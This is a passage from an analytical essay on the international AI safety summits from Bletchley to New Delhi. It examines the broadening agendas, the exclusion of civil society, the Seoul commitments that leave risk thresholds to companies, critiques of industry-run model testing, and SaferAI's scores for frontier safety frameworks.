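| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Main subject |
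| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Six of thirteen paragraphs |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | No | One short paragraph |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | A section on "secure and trusted" AI |

Summits with broader agendas got more signatures, though their hosts also invited far more people. It is much less clear that the broader agendas won over the countries that matter most for frontier AI. China signed at Bletchley, where the agenda was narrowest, but declined to sign in Seoul after the hosts had widened it. In Paris, the United States reportedly objected to the text's references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, and to its emphasis on multilateral governance. Britain, which had started the series,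 complained that the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

The United States rejoined the signatories in New Delhi, but the text required almost nothing of it. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique had said in Paris that when so many countries draft a text together, they tend to settle on the lowest common denominator.

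The New Delhi summit was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation, but it coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, said the timing had kept important participants away, according to a separate Brookings commentary.

### How much of the shift began in Seoul

The Seoul summit set a precedent that later hosts could cite when they put innovation and access on the agenda. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada credited South Korea with broadening the discussion and "setting the stage for the next summit".

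But the later hosts had their own reasons. Macron wanted to present France as Europe's leader in AI, and India wanted to speak for developing countries. By the time the American and British governments refused to sign in Paris, Donald Trump had returned to office and rescinded his predecessor's AI safety initiatives. None of this followed from anything agreed in Seoul. Writers in 2026 tend to date the change to the Paris summit. Sinha (2026), in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, wrote that the move from safety to innovation began at the French summit and saw New Delhi as its "logical conclusion". Transformer described safety as the "sole focus" of the first two summits, which is wrong about Seoul but suggests how slight Seoul's changes came to look.

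In a memo written before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues made a similar distinction. They described Seoul as a precedent for discussing advanced AI together with its opportunities, and Paris as a move into subjects not specific to advanced AI, such as misinformation in general. This distinction is slightly generous to Seoul, where ministers also discussed misinformation. The memo concluded that both earlier summits had succeeded, but it drew partly on a workshop with their organisers, who had some interest in that conclusion.

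Its main recommendation was to split the summits into two tracks. In the first, countries with advanced AI industries would discuss how to govern the most capable models, with the leading companies as members or observers. The sixteen suggested members include China, India and the EU. In the second, a larger group, invited mainly by the host, would discuss how AI can serve the public. Summits would be annual, with smaller meetings in between to check progress on earlier promises. The previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together so that no single government could drop the core subject.

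That arrangement would have made it harder for France to let the thresholds disappear, but it would also leave most of the world out of discussions of the most dangerous models. Lucia Velasco defended that exclusion to Transformer, asking why an AI superpower would discuss its national security with a country that has no advanced AI of its own. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream safety conversations had already left out too much of developing countries' expertise and experience.

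## Who was invited and who wrote the rules

Six South Korean organisations had made a complaint similar to Adams's about the Seoul summit itself, in a joint statement on 20 May 2024, the day before it opened. They published it through the lawyers' association Minbyun, whose digital committee was one of the six. The others included People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the digital rights network Jinbonet and a campaign for free health care. The groups thought a summit on AI's risks was worthwhile but objected to how the hosts were running it.

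According to the statement, the organisers had not invited groups that criticised the South Korean government's AI policies, and the official web page did not properly disclose how the summit would work or which outsiders would take part. The six groups argued that the public would struggle to trust rules made this way. They also disputed the hosts' idea of inclusion. Lee, the science minister, had spoken of sharing AI's benefits and narrowing gaps. The groups wanted developing countries and marginalised people to take part in governing AI, "not just as beneficiaries or consumers", and to do so in an open forum instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries".

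More than 100 civil society organisations, including trade unions, had already signed an open letter calling the Bletchley summit "a missed opportunity", according to Computer Weekly. The leaders in Seoul seemed to accept this criticism, since they committed in the Declaration to "actively" include a wide range of stakeholders.

The "elite club" charge fits the leaders' session well. Nam (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, reported that the hosts had invited the G7 countries, Singapore, Australia, and the heads of international bodies such as the United Nations. The charge fits the ministers' meeting less well because India, the Philippines and Rwanda took part.

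### Who the guests were

The UK government's list names nine academic and civil society guests. Four are universities or research institutions: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, Seoul National University and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. The other five are the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Future of Life Institute, Humane Intelligence and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety. The list includes no trade union. Four Korean companies attended, but the only Korean guests from outside government and business were the two universities.

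The Guardian's *Seoul summit showcases UK's progress on trying to make advanced AI safe* (2024) supports the six groups' account that no Korean civil society organisation was present. It also reports that the organisers invited only the largest AI businesses. Roeland Decorte, president of the AI Founders Association, feared that this would confine the discussion to "flashy large-scale models" that only a handful of companies can afford to build.

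At the ministers' meeting, 22 people from companies, academia and civil society joined 21 government and international delegations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*. The companies had signed the Commitments the day before, so even the invited guests could not have changed the text at the meeting. An invitation would have let the Korean groups voice their views, but not change what the companies had promised.

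The AI Global Forum, held alongside the summit, was more open in that anyone could watch its afternoon sessions live on YouTube. Cho, the foreign minister, had called it a "multi-stakeholder platform", but its speakers came from a narrower range than that suggests. One session was about guaranteeing digital rights, which Jinbonet campaigns on. The Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite* names a university president, a Korean vice-minister, a Polish official, the head of a software industry association, and staff from Amazon's cloud business and Naver. It mentions nobody from a rights group, though it may have left out some speakers.

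The plans for the events had been equally narrow. The Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Advisory Group Leading Global AI Norms* reported that the science ministry had set up an advisory group to help prepare the summit and to reflect the views of Korean industry and academia. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-UK Joint 'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held from Next Month* reported that the government meant to fill the Forum with officials and leading figures from industry and academia. The ministry seems not to have thought of civil society as a participant.

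The South Korean government does not appear to have answered the six groups directly. The closest thing to a reply is Lee's closing statement, quoted in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024), that governments, companies, academia and civil society "from various countries" had worked together. That is true of the foreign organisations, but the complaint was about Korean ones. Organisers could fairly say that a mini summit had few seats, although they found room for four Korean companies.

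Some attendees were also dissatisfied. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024), Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the shortage of unions and civil society groups had been a big criticism of the Bletchley summit and had "not necessarily been remedied". He saw the same problem in the new safety institutes, whose leaders had little contact with such groups.

Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, doubted that academics could fill the gap. Companies fund much AI research and own the computing power it needs, he said, so they influence which questions researchers ask. He wanted governments to fund expertise independent of the companies.

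*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that governments gradually gave outsiders more opportunities to take part between Bletchley and New Delhi, but that meaningful participation remained limited. According to Brookings, critics of the New Delhi summit complained of "corporate capture" and said it had physically excluded civil society.

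### The choices the text leaves to companies

Lee said that the companies had established the Commitments "in collaboration with" the two host governments, in the UK government's announcement. That does not settle who proposed which clause. The text, archived by AGORA, does show who makes the decisions once a company has signed:

| Decision | Who makes it under the Commitments |
|---|---|
| Where the risk threshold lies | The company, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate" |
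| Whether to take outside tests into account | The company, "as appropriate" |
| Whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue | The company |
| What to withhold from the public | The company, weighing risk and commercial secrecy against the benefit to society |
| Whether outsiders help to judge its risks and its compliance | The company, which must explain how they do so, "if at all" |

The text does not define "trusted actors", so a company could satisfy that clause by consulting a friendly adviser. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to companies deciding both what is dangerous and what to do about it. TechRepublic reported that she wanted institutions that would draw the line "from the perspective of the people affected".

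Cantwell-Corn went further and called voluntary rules "a classic play by powerful industries" to avoid binding ones. He described the Commitments as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Imane Bello of the Future of Life Institute, who otherwise praised the summit, also saw an element of capture and said nobody would ask drug companies to write their own rules.

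Davies argued that governments negotiating before they have legal powers are in a weak position, because companies "can simply decide to walk away". If legislators then turn the result into law, they may be enforcing standards that industry chose. He therefore wanted regulators to have the power to keep a product off the market before any further talks began. This is a stronger objection than Cantwell-Corn's because it holds even if the companies signed in good faith.

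### Tests and accountability

Companies also influence the tests that are supposed to show whether a model is dangerous. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed dozens of people who work on evaluating AI models and published its conclusions four days before the summit. Many of them thought current testing practice served companies better than regulators or the public. Large developers have commercial reasons to test how well a model performs and whether it might embarrass them, but weaker reasons to look for harms to society as a whole.

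The institute also found technical weaknesses that a company could exploit. A developer can train a model on the questions in a test, or choose tests its model is likely to pass. It can also submit one version for testing and release another, and even a small change may undo a model's safety features. Outside testers usually just send a model prompts and read its answers, without seeing its training data. The institute compared the arrangement to testing new drugs against standards that the manufacturer alone has set.

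Its evidence came from interviews, and it covered voluntary testing in general, before the companies had signed in Seoul. But the criticism also applies to the Seoul commitments, because a threshold based on a model's capabilities is only as reliable as the test used to measure them.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, asked a broader question: whether voluntary commitments meet the standards that political theory sets for legitimate authority. Rost rated six ways of governing AI or a comparable technology, among them the EU AI Act, American regulation of medical devices and the UK institute. The voluntary commitments, which covered the Seoul text, the White House pledges and companies' own policies, did worst. They were "failing" on four of six dimensions:

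- legitimacy, which requires public reasons that the people affected could accept;
- accountability;
- non-domination, which requires that those people can contest decisions;
- resilience, which requires that the arrangement survive the failure of one part.

They were "strained" on the other two dimensions, being able to correct or halt a system and placing authority at the right level.

Accountability in this scheme requires three things: outsiders can see what a company does, some body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. Rost concluded that none of the three worked. That is too harsh on visibility, since most signatories have published frameworks and the UK institute has tested some of their models. It is fair on explanations and consequences, at least for the voluntary commitments themselves. American medical device regulation, by contrast, got the top rating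 for accountability because the regulator can recall a product.

The ratings are one person's judgement, as Rost acknowledges, and another analyst might rate borderline cases differently. A voluntary promise could also be expected to fail a test that requires someone to impose consequences. Rost included voluntary commitments because they were the rules that applied in practice to the most capable models, and credited the companies with investing more in safety than any law required.

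### The case for letting developers go first

Several supporters saw the Commitments as a step towards regulation. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in the British announcement that they helped to lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Gillian Hadfield, speaking as an academic at the University of Toronto, also called them a step towards effective regulation. She said that governments and the public could not see enough of frontier models to assess them, and she valued the Commitments for increasing transparency and leaving room to adapt as the technology changed. Anna Makanju of OpenAI, a company that benefits from this flexibility, likewise praised their emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science".

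Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop told Computer Weekly that he would rather have company leaders state publicly what they would do than trust politicians to regulate long-term problems they did not fully understand. But he was not impressed by what the companies had promised in Seoul, because OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term risks.

Good rules were hard to write in 2024. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the Effective Altruism Forum post, describes the level of the thresholds and the adequacy of the precautions as "absolutely crucial" but hard to set commitments about. Davies responded to this difficulty by pointing to medicines, for which governments set a high bar and gave regulators the power to refuse approval without waiting for the evidence. Detailed standards developed from there.

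Supporters can also point out that the text gives governments a role, as advisers on thresholds and as parties to international agreements. The agreement on severe risks that ministers planned in Seoul would have limited the companies' freedom considerably, but the Paris statement left it out. Governments are therefore partly responsible for how much the companies still decide alone.

### What the companies wrote

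If the Commitments were a sensible first step in a young field, the companies' frameworks should be weak mainly where the science is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, provides a rough test of this. It scores twelve frameworks from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more checked it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

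Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers caution that low scores "may be natural" in a field much younger than the industries they used as a benchmark. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice of any of its peers on every criterion.

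| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance inside the company | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The field is young, which explains some of this. Even the best practices combined score only 39% on analysing risks, which includes setting thresholds, so perhaps nobody yet knows how to do it well. But the field's youth is a poor excuse for the results on governance. Companies can appoint a senior executive responsible for risk without new science, yet the median score for doing so was 0%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

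The scores are based on what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. SaferAI ranked Meta just above Google DeepMind, while the rating project AI Lab Watch ranked Meta far below it. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. These problems don't much affect the finding on governance, because it rests on a gap between the typical company and the best ones.

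Companies were free to choose their own thresholds, and Cohere's framework omitted the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, arguing that research on it was immature. Yet Canada, where Cohere is based, had signed the Ministerial Statement, which lists self-copying among the severe risks.

xAI put specific capability thresholds in its draft framework of February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.
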